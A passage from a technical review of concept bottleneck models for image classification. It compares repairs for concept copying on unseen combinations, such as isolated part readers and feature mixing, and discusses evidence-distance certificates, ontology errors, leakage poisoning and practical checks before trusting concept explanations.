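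Longer training raised the joint CBM's certified risk from 82% after five passes through the training data to 91% after 30. Over the same period, its accuracy on complete birds of familiar classes rose from 93.4% to 94.7%, so someone who monitored only familiar classes would have concluded that the extra training had helped. In this comparison, a separate network, the localizer, searched for the parts, and any part it couldn't find counted as unseen.

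### Learning only from visible parts

Ngo and colleagues computed each part's loss only on images where that part was visible, so that training would not reward guesses about missing parts. They used this loss with the same localizer.

They tried both changes on the joint CBM and on full-image readers, five separate networks that each receive the whole picture and name one part. The table gives certified risk on new classes:

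| Training labels | Joint CBM | Joint CBM with localizer | Full-image readers | Full-image readers with localizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 88.8% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% |
| Visible parts only | 72.1% | 60.1% | 16.3% | 5.6% |

The starting values are a little below the 93% and 33% of the original models because they come from a new training run with different confidence thresholds.

For the full-image readers, the two changes together cut the risk to about a fifth and raised coverage from 41% to 49%. Access to the whole image was therefore only part of the problem. Much of the original 33% risk came from labels for parts that the pictures didn't show, and from naming such parts at test time.

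The joint CBM improved too, but most of its certificates were still wrong. It read visible tails correctly 42% of the time, up from 26%, compared with 73% for the full-image readers. It also continued to copy. The copying measure $\lambda$, which compares readings with the suspected source visible and covered, was 0.034–0.045 for the joint CBM and 0.004–0.008 for the full-image readers. Sharing one network among all the parts seems to encourage copying even when the labels don't. With the same two changes, a CEM scored 72% and the attribute-prototype model scored 40%.

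### Deleting unwanted concepts and retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found that when a person sees a model relying on the wrong concepts, deleting those concepts is often not enough. They worked mainly with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images in which the background, water or land, usually matches the type of bird. One of their models used CLIP to score phrases such as "hooked seabird beak", "beach" and "forest". Six people each chose which concepts to delete.

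Deletion lowered accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining afterwards raised it to 33.2%, but in one example the retrained model replaced "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo".

Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to decide how much each training image should count. It makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between bird and background. A small classifier then estimates the probability $\eta$ that an image's label and background scores came from the shuffled copy, and the image gets the weight

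$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With a perfect classifier, this weight is the frequency a pairing would have if bird and background were independent, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and 5% of waterbirds appear over land. Waterbirds over land then make up 2.5% of the images instead of the 25% expected under independence, so each gets a weight of 10, while a waterbird over water gets about 0.5. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted backgrounds into images with low weights.

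This raised accuracy on the worst combination to 51.9%, but the standard deviation across sessions was 16 points. In a test on CelebA, a language model chose the concepts to delete. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

These tests measure whether the class depends on the background, but they don't show whether the "hooked seabird beak" score comes from the beak. Like loss weighting, the method needs at least a few examples of the unusual pairing, because it can only give weight to existing images.

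### Mixing features from two images

Mixing the features of different images avoids that limit. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect when a picture breaks a given rule, such as "if there is tableware, there is a bottle", without any real violations to learn from. Their rule network takes one feature vector for each side of the rule. In what they call chimera training, the vectors come from different images. If the first image contains tableware and the second has no bottle, the pair breaks the rule, so its label follows from logic alone. At test time, both vectors come from the same image.

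On OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs, a network with chimera training detected rule violations with an AUROC of 0.899. Multiplying the separate concept probabilities gave 0.821, and the same network trained without mixed pairs scored 0.500, no better than guessing. On VidOR, a set of real videos, the same three methods scored 0.724, 0.490 and 0.500. A simpler network that judged the whole rule at once did nearly as well when trained on mixed pairs, so the benefit came from the training data rather than the architecture.

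The gain is relevant here because a picture with tableware but no bottle is an unseen combination if training never included one. But Ascárate and colleagues scored only the predictions about the rule, not the predictions of the concepts it uses. The method also leaves the image encoder unchanged, and no mixed pair contains a *single* picture with tableware and no bottle. If the encoder confuses tableware with bottles, chimera training therefore does nothing to separate them.

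### How isolated readers work

An isolated reader limits the picture itself. The version that Ngo and colleagues built for FunnyBirds works in five steps:

1. A localizer processes the whole image and marks which pixels belong to the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. It finds the parts but doesn't name their variants.
2. For each part, the program cuts out the box around the marked pixels, paints everything outside the part grey, and resizes the crop to 96 × 96 pixels.
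3. A separate ResNet-18 processes each crop and gives a probability for every variant of that part, plus one for "absent".
4. The system reports a part as unseen if the localizer marks fewer than 15 pixels, if "absent" has the highest probability, or if the best variant falls below a confidence threshold. About 1% of correct readings on validation images fall below this threshold.
5. The remaining readings go to the same decoder as before.

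Of the 3,274 certificates for new classes, 14 (0.4%) were wrong. Coverage was 52%, compared with 46% for the joint CBM. Many test birds lack parts, so even a perfect reader could certify only about 68% of the images.

The option to report a part as unseen matters most when the missing part is needed to identify the class. Ngo and colleagues took images whose visible parts identified a single class, then painted over a part so that the remaining parts fit several classes. The isolated readers issued a certificate for 2.3% of these altered images, compared with 60% for the joint CBM. The full-image readers trained on visible parts issued one for 30.5%, although their risk on ordinary test images was only 5.6%.

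The safeguards in step 4 overlap. Removing the "absent" output did not change certified risk as long as the threshold stayed, and removing the threshold raised the risk only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Replacing the localizer's masks with perfect ones at test time unexpectedly raised the risk to 4.9%, because the readers had been trained on the localizer's imperfect outlines and misread small parts when the outlines changed.

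### What the crop contributes

The design differs from a joint CBM in many ways at once. To find out which differences matter, Ngo and colleagues varied what each reader receives:

| Input to each reader | Certified risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Part only, surroundings grey | 0.5% | 52% |
| The same crops, all processed by one shared network | 0.9% | 52% |
| Square crop as large as the part | 1.0% | 51% |
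| Square crop three times as large | 0.8% | 51% |
| Three times as large, shifted off the part's centre | 1.2% | 51% |
| Three times as large, at original size and position in the image | 1.1% | 50% |
| Full image, visible-part labels and localizer | 5.6% | 49% |
| Full image, standard labels, no localizer | 33.0% | 32% |

Every version with a risk near 1% processes a limited window around each part in a separate pass through the network. Crops that included the surroundings did about as well as masked ones, so masking isn't necessary. Separate networks aren't necessary either, because one network can process the five crops in turn. Centring and enlarging the part made little difference.

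Comparing with the last row exaggerates the value of the window, because that model also had standard labels and no localizer. Comparing with the 5.6% above it is fairer, and gives a ratio of about five to one between the full image and the large crops.

The window doesn't seem to work by hiding the other parts, since the largest crops contained 2.7 other parts on average. The wing reader had apparently learned to ignore the tail, which appeared in 99% of the large wing crops. Painting the tail grey changed how often this reader reported the wing that usually accompanies that tail by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points for the joint CBM.

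The benefit seems to arise during training. When Ngo and colleagues gave large windows at test time to readers trained on full images, the readers' risk fell only from 5.6% to 4.5%. Readers trained on the same kind of window had a risk of 1.1%. If a reader always receives a window around the wing, what wings look like may be the easiest thing for it to learn, but the experiments don't establish this.

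Limiting the features after the network has processed the whole image works less well. In the mask-pooling model, one network turns the full image into a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors, and each part's prediction uses the average of the vectors inside that part's mask. This model used the same localizer and learned only from parts the localizer found, but its certified risk was 13.8%, at 37% coverage. Each vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the image before the averaging. Each grid cell also covers 16 × 16 pixels, more than some small parts occupy, so the model may lack detail. Larger networks lowered its risk to between 4.6% and 6.6%, about ten times that of isolated readers built from the same networks.

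### What isolated readers cost

On familiar classes, the isolated readers were right on 60.5% of the images and the joint CBM on 69.6%. Errors by the localizer and the readers cause most of this gap. Missing parts don't explain it, because a gap remains on complete familiar birds, where the isolated readers were right on 82% and the joint CBM on 93%.

The extra computation is moderate. Training took 2.2 times as much computation as the joint CBM, and processing an image took up to 2.4 times as much. Annotation is a bigger obstacle, since the localizer needs training images with the parts marked. FunnyBirds supplies these marks automatically, but for photographs someone has to draw or click them.

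### Traffic signs

For the traffic signs, Ngo and colleagues used two isolated readers. The frame reader receives the sign with its centre covered and identifies the shape and colours. The content reader receives only the central square, in greyscale, and identifies the pictogram and any text. During training, the researchers sometimes inverted light and dark in this square to make the background colour harder to use as a cue.

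This lowered certified risk on new combinations from 99.8% to 67%, but coverage also fell, from 42% to 32%. Separate networks that received the full sign had a certified risk of 92%. Giving the content reader the square in colour, without the inversion, raised its risk to 81%, so even the colour behind the symbol may have served as a hint about the pictogram.

The square crop also revealed the frame's shape, because it included the slanted edges of triangular and diamond-shaped signs. On upright triangles, 93.5% of the wrong pictograms had appeared with the same frame in training. On square signs, whose edges lie outside the crop, the share was 0.7%. Ngo and colleagues then replaced the square with a disc that excluded the border, which lowered the risk to 47%, or 44% with a larger network. They chose the disc after seeing the test results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

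Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary misreadings. With the original crop, the content reader misread 26% of signs with common pictograms but 67–77% of those with rarer ones. Cropping can keep the frame from influencing how the pictogram is read, but it doesn't help the reader recognize symbols it has rarely encountered. Many of the remaining errors also involve fine distinctions, such as left versus right chevrons.

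### Bird species that training left out

On CUB, Ngo and colleagues held out 50 species at a time. A network first predicted the 15 body points that CUB's annotators had marked, and the program cropped the image around the head, wings, body, tail and legs. A separate check dropped regions that appeared hidden. A separate predictor for each region then predicted its attributes, and the model chose the species whose attribute list best matched those predictions.

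CUB's attribute lists are percentages rather than fixed values, so the decoder can't rule out species one by one as it does for FunnyBirds. Ngo and colleagues used a stability rule instead. The model issues a certificate if at least two regions are visible and removing any one of them leaves the chosen species unchanged. They compared the isolated readers with the other models' most reliable 43% of decisions:

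| Model | Accuracy on new species | Wrong decisions at 43% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated readers | 63.1% | 17.7% |
| Attribute-prototype model | 55.3% | 24.0% |
| Joint reader | 47.9% | 34.3% |

The advantage over the joint reader is clear, but the one over the attribute-prototype model is less certain because the 95% interval for the difference in risk just includes zero. With more splits and training runs, the difference was 6.3 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.5.

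As on FunnyBirds, using crops gave a lower risk than pooling features. In the same run, the risk was 28.1% when features were pooled in the same boxes, and 18.6% for both separate readers and a single network that processed all five crops. Splitting the head reader into five smaller ones lowered the risk further, to 14.9%, and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 67.0%.

All these figures, including the 17.7%, come from an easier problem than a deployed model would face, because the models could choose only among the 50 new species. When the 150 familiar species were also options, the isolated readers issued certificates for about 20% of the images of new species, and 74% of those certificates were wrong. Subtracting a fixed amount from every familiar species' score reduced the error rate to 24%, at 35% coverage, but Ngo and colleagues chose that amount using the test images.

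The method also depends on finding the right regions. In an early version, the body-point network couldn't distinguish hidden regions from visible ones, and the method was no more accurate than the joint reader (40.0% versus 39.6%). The same readers reached 57.4% when given the annotators' points. When the researchers tested the final version with the head painted over, accuracy fell to about 29% for all three models. With per-image labels, the isolated readers' risk was 20.8%, only slightly lower than the attribute-prototype model's 21.6%.

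### Concepts tied to example pictures

Part crops can also help people check what a model has learned a concept to mean. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides an image into parts, masks everything outside each part, and compares the part with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and a part gets the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. People can look through the pictures and correct or delete any prototype whose list is wrong.

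To test this, the researchers trained the model on coloured handwritten digits with some deliberately wrong labels. Correcting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. Without such corrections, the model was about as accurate as a standard CBM on digits and birds but less accurate on celebrity faces, where its concept accuracy was 78.5% and the standard CBM's was 81.3%.

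Colamonaco and colleagues didn't test unseen combinations. Their design should help with new combinations of parts, because it matches each part separately. But when the new combination is of properties within one part, the prototypes could cause the problem they are meant to reveal. For instance, one learned prototype stands for a small, cyan, metal sphere. If training never included a small, cyan, *rubber* sphere, a new one might match that prototype and be classified as metal.

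The bird version is more prone to this problem because it treats the whole image as one part, so each prototype carries the concepts of an entire bird, much like a row in the species table. When a person corrects one concept, the model can also discard every prototype that disagrees with the correction, which changes its predictions for other concepts. This made corrections more effective on CUB, but for a bird with an unfamiliar combination, it could replace correct predictions with the values that usually occur with the corrected one.

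### Attention restricted to one part

Ramachandram keeps the full image but scores each part-specific concept using only one body part's features. A frozen vision transformer, DINOv3, turns the image into 1,024 patch vectors. Twelve attention units, one for each body part, each compute a weighted average of these vectors. A fixed table links each of the 293 part-specific attributes to one unit, so the score for wing colour can use only the wing unit's average. Another unit covers the 19 attributes that describe the whole bird's size and shape.

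The table can't guarantee that the wing unit's attention falls on the wing, so an additional loss pulls the centre of each unit's attention towards the annotated body point. With annotations on only about 27 images, well under 1% of the training set, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with annotations on all of them.

Even when attention falls on the right patches, it can draw on evidence from elsewhere in the image, because a vision transformer exchanges information among patches in every layer. The vector for a wing patch, for example, can already contain information about the beak. The mask-pooling model has the same weakness, and its risk was many times that of isolated readers. Ngo and colleagues treat mask pooling as a simple stand-in for part attention, but neither they nor Ramachandram tested part attention itself on unseen combinations. Part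 attention needs little annotation, which could still be useful for isolated readers, since a localizer trained on a few dozen images would remove one of their main practical drawbacks.

### The repairs compared

In this table, "risk" means certified risk on new classes.

| Change | Source | Result | Cost or limit | Tested on unseen combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight for images with only one of two shapes | Heidemann and colleagues | Icosphere accuracy 71.9% → 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94 | Needs some such images | No, rare in training |
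| One network per concept | Heidemann and colleagues | Other shapes recovered, paired shapes did not | One network for each concept | Yes, generated scenes |
| Early stopping, weight decay, adversarial training | Raman and colleagues | Locality leakage still 0.5 or more | Lower accuracy at the lowest leakage | No |
| Erasing parts in training | Ngo and colleagues | Joint CBM's risk still 93% | No benefit | Yes, generated birds |
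| Swapping parts in training | Ngo and colleagues | Joint CBM's risk 71% | Needs part masks | Yes, generated birds |
| 30 passes instead of five, with localizer | Ngo and colleagues | Joint CBM's risk 82% → 91% | Six times the training | Yes, generated birds |
| Visible-part labels and localizer | Ngo and colleagues | Joint CBM's risk 60%, full-image readers' 5.6% | Needs part masks | Yes, generated birds |
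| Deleting concepts and reweighting | Enouen and Galhotra | Worst-group accuracy 25.8% → 51.9% | Results vary widely | No, unusual backgrounds |
| Mixing features from two images | Ascárate and colleagues | AUROC 0.821 → 0.899 on photographs | Encoder unchanged | Partly, rule violations only |
| Pooling features inside part masks | Ngo and colleagues | Risk 13.8% on generated birds | Needs part masks | Yes, generated and real birds |
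| Isolated readers | Ngo and colleagues | Risk 0.4% on generated birds, 67% on traffic signs, 17.7% on real birds with only new species as options | Needs part annotations, less accurate on familiar generated birds | Yes, all three |
| Concepts tied to prototypes | Colamonaco and colleagues | Concept accuracy 92.8% → 97.8% after corrections | Someone must check the prototypes | No |
| Attention restricted to one part | Ramachandram | With under 1% of images annotated, about three quarters of the pointing accuracy of full annotation | Patch features may carry information about other parts | No |

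## When can a concept explanation be trusted after the data shift?

Whether we can trust a concept explanation after the data shift depends on what has shifted. Concept models perform better than ordinary networks on new backgrounds when the concepts still appear in their usual combinations. When the combinations change, a list of concepts can fit a class perfectly and still be wrong. Such a list is more trustworthy if it would take many separate mistakes to produce it.

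### New backgrounds are an easier test

Koh and colleagues tested new backgrounds with TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species always appeared in the same kind of place, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. For the test, they reassigned the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

| Training mode | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, new backgrounds | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, new backgrounds |
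|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

All the models did much worse, but the concept models' performance fell less. Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds. The background still determines every concept, because each background goes with one species. But to predict "black wing" from the background, a network would have to learn every background that goes with a black-winged species, which is probably harder than learning what a black wing looks like.

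This advantage doesn't carry over to new combinations of concepts. A wing can be much simpler to infer from a beak than from a background, because the same beak and wing may occur together in many species. The test also didn't change which concepts occurred together. Every cuckoo, for example, still had all of a cuckoo's concept values, so inferring the wing from the beak worked as well as before.

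The joint model's low concept error of 7% doesn't rule out copying either. The model named the wrong species on 48% of test images. If it had copied the predicted species' labels each time, its concept error would have been up to about 9% (0.48 × 0.18), by the same estimate as for ordinary CUB. Koh and colleagues caution that robustness depends on the chosen concepts and on the kind of shift.

Noise, blur and low contrast also leave the combinations intact. Ngo and colleagues applied them to images of familiar FunnyBirds classes and compared the best-supported certificates from isolated readers with an equal share of an ordinary network's most confident predictions. When the readers received perfect outlines of the parts, none of their certificates were wrong, compared with 21.2% of the network's predictions. When a trained localizer found the parts instead, 19.7% of the certificates were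 wrong, compared with 2.3% of the predictions. After both systems were trained on corrupted images, their error rates were almost equal, at 0.0% for the readers and 0.1% for the network. The readers' apparent robustness had come from the perfect outlines. The ontology adds little for familiar classes because an ordinary network can learn from examples which parts go with them.

### How many readings have to be wrong?

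For new combinations, Ngo and colleagues treat the ontology as an error-detecting code. Such a code uses only a few of the possible messages, so a transmission error usually produces a message outside the code, which reveals the error. The valid messages in this case are the rows of the ontology, and a misread part usually produces a list that matches no row.

Let $O$ be the set of parts that a model reports, $\hat{v}_g$ its reading for part $g$, and $C_g(y)$ the values that class $y$ allows for that part. The readings that rule out a rival class $y'$ are

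$$R(y') = \{g \in O : \hat{v}_g \notin C_g(y')\}.$$

The evidence distance $d$ is the size of the smallest such set across all rivals of the certified class $\hat{y}$:

$$d = \min_{y' \neq \hat{y}} |R(y')|.$$

Class 24 in FunnyBirds differs from class 10 only in its wing. Only the wing rules out class 10, so a correct certificate for class 24 has $d = 1$, no matter how many other parts the model uses.

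A certificate can be wrong only if at least $d$ readings are wrong. If it is wrong, the true class is one of the rivals, which at least $d$ readings ruled out. Those readings must all be wrong, because correct readings would have fitted the true class. This holds even if the errors are related, provided the ontology includes the true class and describes it correctly.

Getting a probability takes a further assumption. Suppose a model reports $m$ parts and misreads each one independently with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then

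$$P(\text{wrong certificate with distance at least } d) \leq \binom{m}{d}\,\varepsilon^d,$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $d$ parts. For five readings with a 2% error rate, the bound is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 at $d = 1$ and 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004 at $d = 2$.

These figures are shares of all images, so the error rate among certificates could be higher. If a tenth of images receive a certificate with a distance of 2 or more, errors on 0.4% of all images could mean that 4% of those certificates are wrong.

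The same reasoning counts against short explanations. If we shorten a certificate's list of readings until each one left is the only one that excludes some rival class, a single misreading can make the explanation point to the wrong class. A longer list with some redundancy is safer.

### One shortcut can cause several errors

The probability bound fails when misreadings have a common cause. Suppose a model infers both the wing and the tail from the beak, and this makes it misread both on 2% of images. If the two errors were independent, each with a 2% rate, we would expect them to occur together on only 0.04% of images. On new combinations, relying on the beak could make the model misread both parts on nearly every image.

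At worst, the model identifies the most similar familiar class and outputs that class's parts. If that class differs from all others in three parts, the certificate has $d = 3$, although the model made only one mistake. A large evidence distance therefore provides little reassurance with a joint CBM, whose errors often consist of predicting parts that usually appear with the other parts.

Isolated readers make such copying less likely, and their results on FunnyBirds fit the theory. Across familiar and new classes, 22 of 3,529 certificates with $d = 1$ were wrong, compared with none of 1,195 with $d = 2$ or more. If the second group had the same error rate as the first, we would expect about seven wrong certificates in it.

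However, certificates with a larger distance also tend to be based on more readings, which could explain the difference. Of the 22 errors, 16 came from certificates with only two or three readings, where a distance of 2 is rare. Among certificates with four or five readings, 6 of 2,240 were wrong at $d = 1$ and none of 1,186 at higher distances. When Ngo and colleagues compared only certificates with the same number of readings, the difference was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.11$). The absence of wrong certificates at $d = 2$ or more also can't confirm the bound, because the readers misread so few parts that independent errors would have produced only about 0.4 of them.

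On traffic signs, the isolated readers produced 29 certificates with $d = 2$ for new combinations, and all 29 were wrong. Nearly every new sign differs from some other sign in only one value, so a correct certificate for it has $d = 1$, and a certificate with $d = 2$ almost always names the wrong sign. In 16 of the 29 cases, the reader for the centre of the sign had misread both the pictogram and the text. Ngo and colleagues tried counting separate readers instead of separate concepts, but all 14 certificates with two readers against every rival were wrong too.

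On familiar signs, only 2 of 1,401 certificates with $d = 2$ or more were wrong (about 0.1%), compared with 105 of 8,265 at $d = 1$. On new signs, all certificates with $d = 2$ or more were wrong. Before relying on $d$, a user should check in the ontology how far each expected new class is from its nearest rival. If that distance is 1, a certificate with $d = 2$ cannot be correct for that class.

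### Ignored rivals, wrong tables and hidden parts

Even nearly perfect readings don't guarantee a reliable decision. Ngo and colleagues showed this by keeping the isolated readers' output for new FunnyBirds classes and changing only the steps that followed.

They first replaced the decoder with one that picks the best-fitting class and accepts it if at least two readings agree, without checking whether the readings rule out the other classes. Certified risk rose from 0.5% to 15.4%, while coverage rose from 52% to 79%. The errors came mainly from decisions with two or three agreeing parts. Across the three splits, 55–58% of decisions with two agreeing parts were wrong, as were 12–21% of those with three. Two parts can easily fit several classes. When they kept only the decisions with the most agreement, to match the original 52% coverage, the risk was still 3.7%, seven times the original decoder's.

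On real birds, the choice of decoder mattered much less. A rule that counted agreeing regions had a risk of 19.4%, compared with 17.7% for the stability rule, which requires the chosen species to stay the same when any one region is removed. The readers make more mistakes on real birds, so a better decoder probably helps less.

Errors in the ontology did more damage:

| Share of wrong entries | Certified risk |
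|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 38% |

If 5% of table entries are wrong, a class with five parts has a 23% chance of at least one wrong entry. Reading the affected part correctly then rules out the true class. Often no class fits the readings and the system abstains, but sometimes exactly one wrong class fits. Errors on this scale are realistic, given how many entries Ngo and colleagues had to correct in their traffic-sign table.

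Hidden parts can also lead to unjustified decisions. In the earlier test that hid a decisive part, the joint CBM still assigned a single class to 60% of the images. Using its confidence instead of its certificate lowered that figure only to 31%, even with a threshold strict enough for 1% error on familiar classes. The attribute-prototype model assigned a class to 15.5% of the images, the model that pools features inside part masks to 17%, and the isolated readers to 2.3%.

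The stability rule shows a related weakness on images of real birds. In one example, the researchers covered the head of a black-footed albatross. The system detected that the head was hidden, but it still certified "rusty blackbird" because its decision was stable across the visible body and tail. Across all images where the system detected a hidden head, 41% of the decisions it issued under this rule were wrong.

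Ngo and colleagues then tried a stricter rule. For each rival species, it assumes that the hidden regions look exactly as they should for that rival, and it accepts the decision only if no rival wins. With the head covered, the system abstained on 98% of images. On ordinary images, the stricter rule reduced coverage only from 43% to 40%, with a risk of 17.3%. Detecting a missing part is therefore useful only if the decision also allows for what that part might have shown.

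### Correcting concepts on shifted images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that human correction, meant as a safeguard when a model misreads an image, can fail on shifted images. This happens particularly in models that give the label predictor information beyond the concept scores.

In a standard CBM, correcting a concept replaces its score with a fixed value. If a person corrects every concept, the label predictor receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy. In a CEM, the correction selects the "present" or "absent" vector, but the network computes both from the image, so any distortion from noise remains after the correction.

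Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They tested it mainly with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. With all concepts corrected, the standard CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, while the CEM was much less accurate on the noisy ones. The researchers propose that, after a correction, a model should at minimum be as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts.

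Their own model, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information only when it is reliable. It gives each concept a fixed vector $\bar{c}$ and adds an image-dependent vector $r(x)$ in proportion to the model's certainty:

$$c = \bar{c} + \big(1 - H(p)\big)\, r(x).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability $p$. It is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The model keeps about 92% of the image-dependent vector at $p = 0.99$, but 3% at $p = 0.6$. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. Its largest gain over the CEM was about 48 percentage points, on animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts.

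The researchers also tested blur, lower resolution, geometric distortion and changed backgrounds, but not new combinations of concepts. MixCEM's safeguard may not work for new combinations, because it relies on the model being uncertain. A model that has learned a co-occurrence shortcut can be confident and wrong, as the joint CBM was on new FunnyBirds classes. In such cases, MixCEM would keep nearly all of the image-dependent information.

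New combinations also make it harder for people to know what to correct. When the joint CBM predicts class 10's wing on a class 24 bird, the list of parts matches a familiar class, so people can't spot the mistake from the list alone. Someone who compares the predicted wing with the photograph can correct it, and a decoder with a correct ontology will then output class 24. A trained label predictor might still get the class wrong, because that combination was not in its training data.

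### Should one concept influence another?

Some researchers deliberately use one concept to predict another, which we have so far treated as a fault. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses the problem that people may have to correct many concepts before the predicted class changes. After each correction, its method uses the statistical relationships between concepts to update the remaining ones. This improved concept and class accuracy on real datasets, so people needed to make fewer corrections. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, similarly use corrected concepts to fill in uncertain ones. Their example is that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails.

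Using a correction to one concept to update others works as long as the relationships between concepts in the training data still hold. In the toy dataset of red and blue beaks, no blue-beaked bird in training had a long tail. If a person corrected the beak to "blue", a method that relied on those frequencies would change an uncertain tail reading to "short". That reading would be wrong for a new bird with a blue beak and a long tail, even though the beak correction was right.

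In a position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga defends a different use of extra information, which is to make up for an incomplete concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign only if the representation contains the information about the class that the listed concepts lack, and the information that belongs to a concept is in the part of the representation that a correction overwrites.

To encourage this, training also penalises class errors that remain when every concept is set to its true value. In one test on CUB, models had only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model trained this way, with 500 extra unlabelled outputs alongside the concepts, identified 73.3% of birds correctly. An independently trained CBM without extra outputs identified 47.6%. The two models detected the 22 concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 93.7% and 93.9% respectively.

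The paper also compares the five largest weights behind each species prediction. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two training runs of the independent CBM did (4.5). Without the additional training term, they shared only 2.0. So the model with extra outputs seems to use the listed concepts in much the same way. But 500 small weights can add up to a large influence, and the gain of 26 points depends on information that the concept list doesn't show.

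Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a CBM without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate. This is a good argument when the concept scores are grounded. The paper acknowledges that leakage can make corrections less effective after a shift and can encourage shortcuts. It calls these concerns legitimate but sets them aside as general problems of neural networks, so its defence doesn't cover unseen combinations.

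Parisini and colleagues take a stricter view of leakage. They propose separate measures for leaked information about the class and about other concepts, and guidelines for reducing both. Raman and colleagues had already responded, in their locality study, to the suggestion that ignoring locality might be a benefit. They accept that correlations can make concept scores more accurate, but argue that a score should show that a concept is present, and that a score inferred from correlations no longer explains the prediction.

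Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik also co-wrote the locality study, so the same researchers have argued for both approaches. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to name familiar species accurately with few human corrections, using correlations makes sense because the user cares about the class and the correlations are likely to hold.

If a person treats each concept as an observation, the scores need to be grounded. Suppose a model for knee X-rays reports both a narrowed joint and a bone spur, but inferred the spur from the narrowing. A radiologist who counted these as two findings would overestimate the evidence for severe arthritis. Grounding also matters for recognising a new class from its description, which is only useful if the model reports what the image shows. A system could serve both purposes by showing the score from the part itself separately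 from the score adjusted for other concepts.

### Checks before relying on an explanation

A user with access to the model and some labelled images can test most of this directly. The labels should describe each image separately, because labels copied from the species can make a shortcut look correct.

1. Compare the combinations in the training data with those expected in use. If a concept value has appeared with only one value of another concept, ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the model distinguishes them.

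2. Train a copy of the model without some existing combinations and test it on those, with familiar classes among the possible answers. Count the errors among the decisions it issues and check whether the wrong readings are the usual companions of other parts. If none of 300 independent decisions is wrong, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for combinations like those tested.

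3. Cover a part, then replace it. A system that can abstain should report a covered part as unseen. Replacing the part is the stronger test, since a grounded score should follow the new part even when the rest of the bird suggests the old one.

4. Check the ontology against photographs, and calculate how many parts separate each class from its nearest rival. Classes that differ in only one part deserve extra test images, because a single misreading can confuse them.

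5. If people will correct the model, add noise or blur to some test images, give every concept its true value, and compare class accuracy with that on the clean versions. Any remaining gap must come from information outside the corrected scores.

6. For an important individual decision, find the smallest set of readings that still rules out every other class, and compare those parts with the image. This is the one place where a short explanation is an advantage, because it leaves less to check. If those readings are right and the ontology correctly describes the true class, the decision is right, even if the model misread other parts or inferred them from a shortcut.
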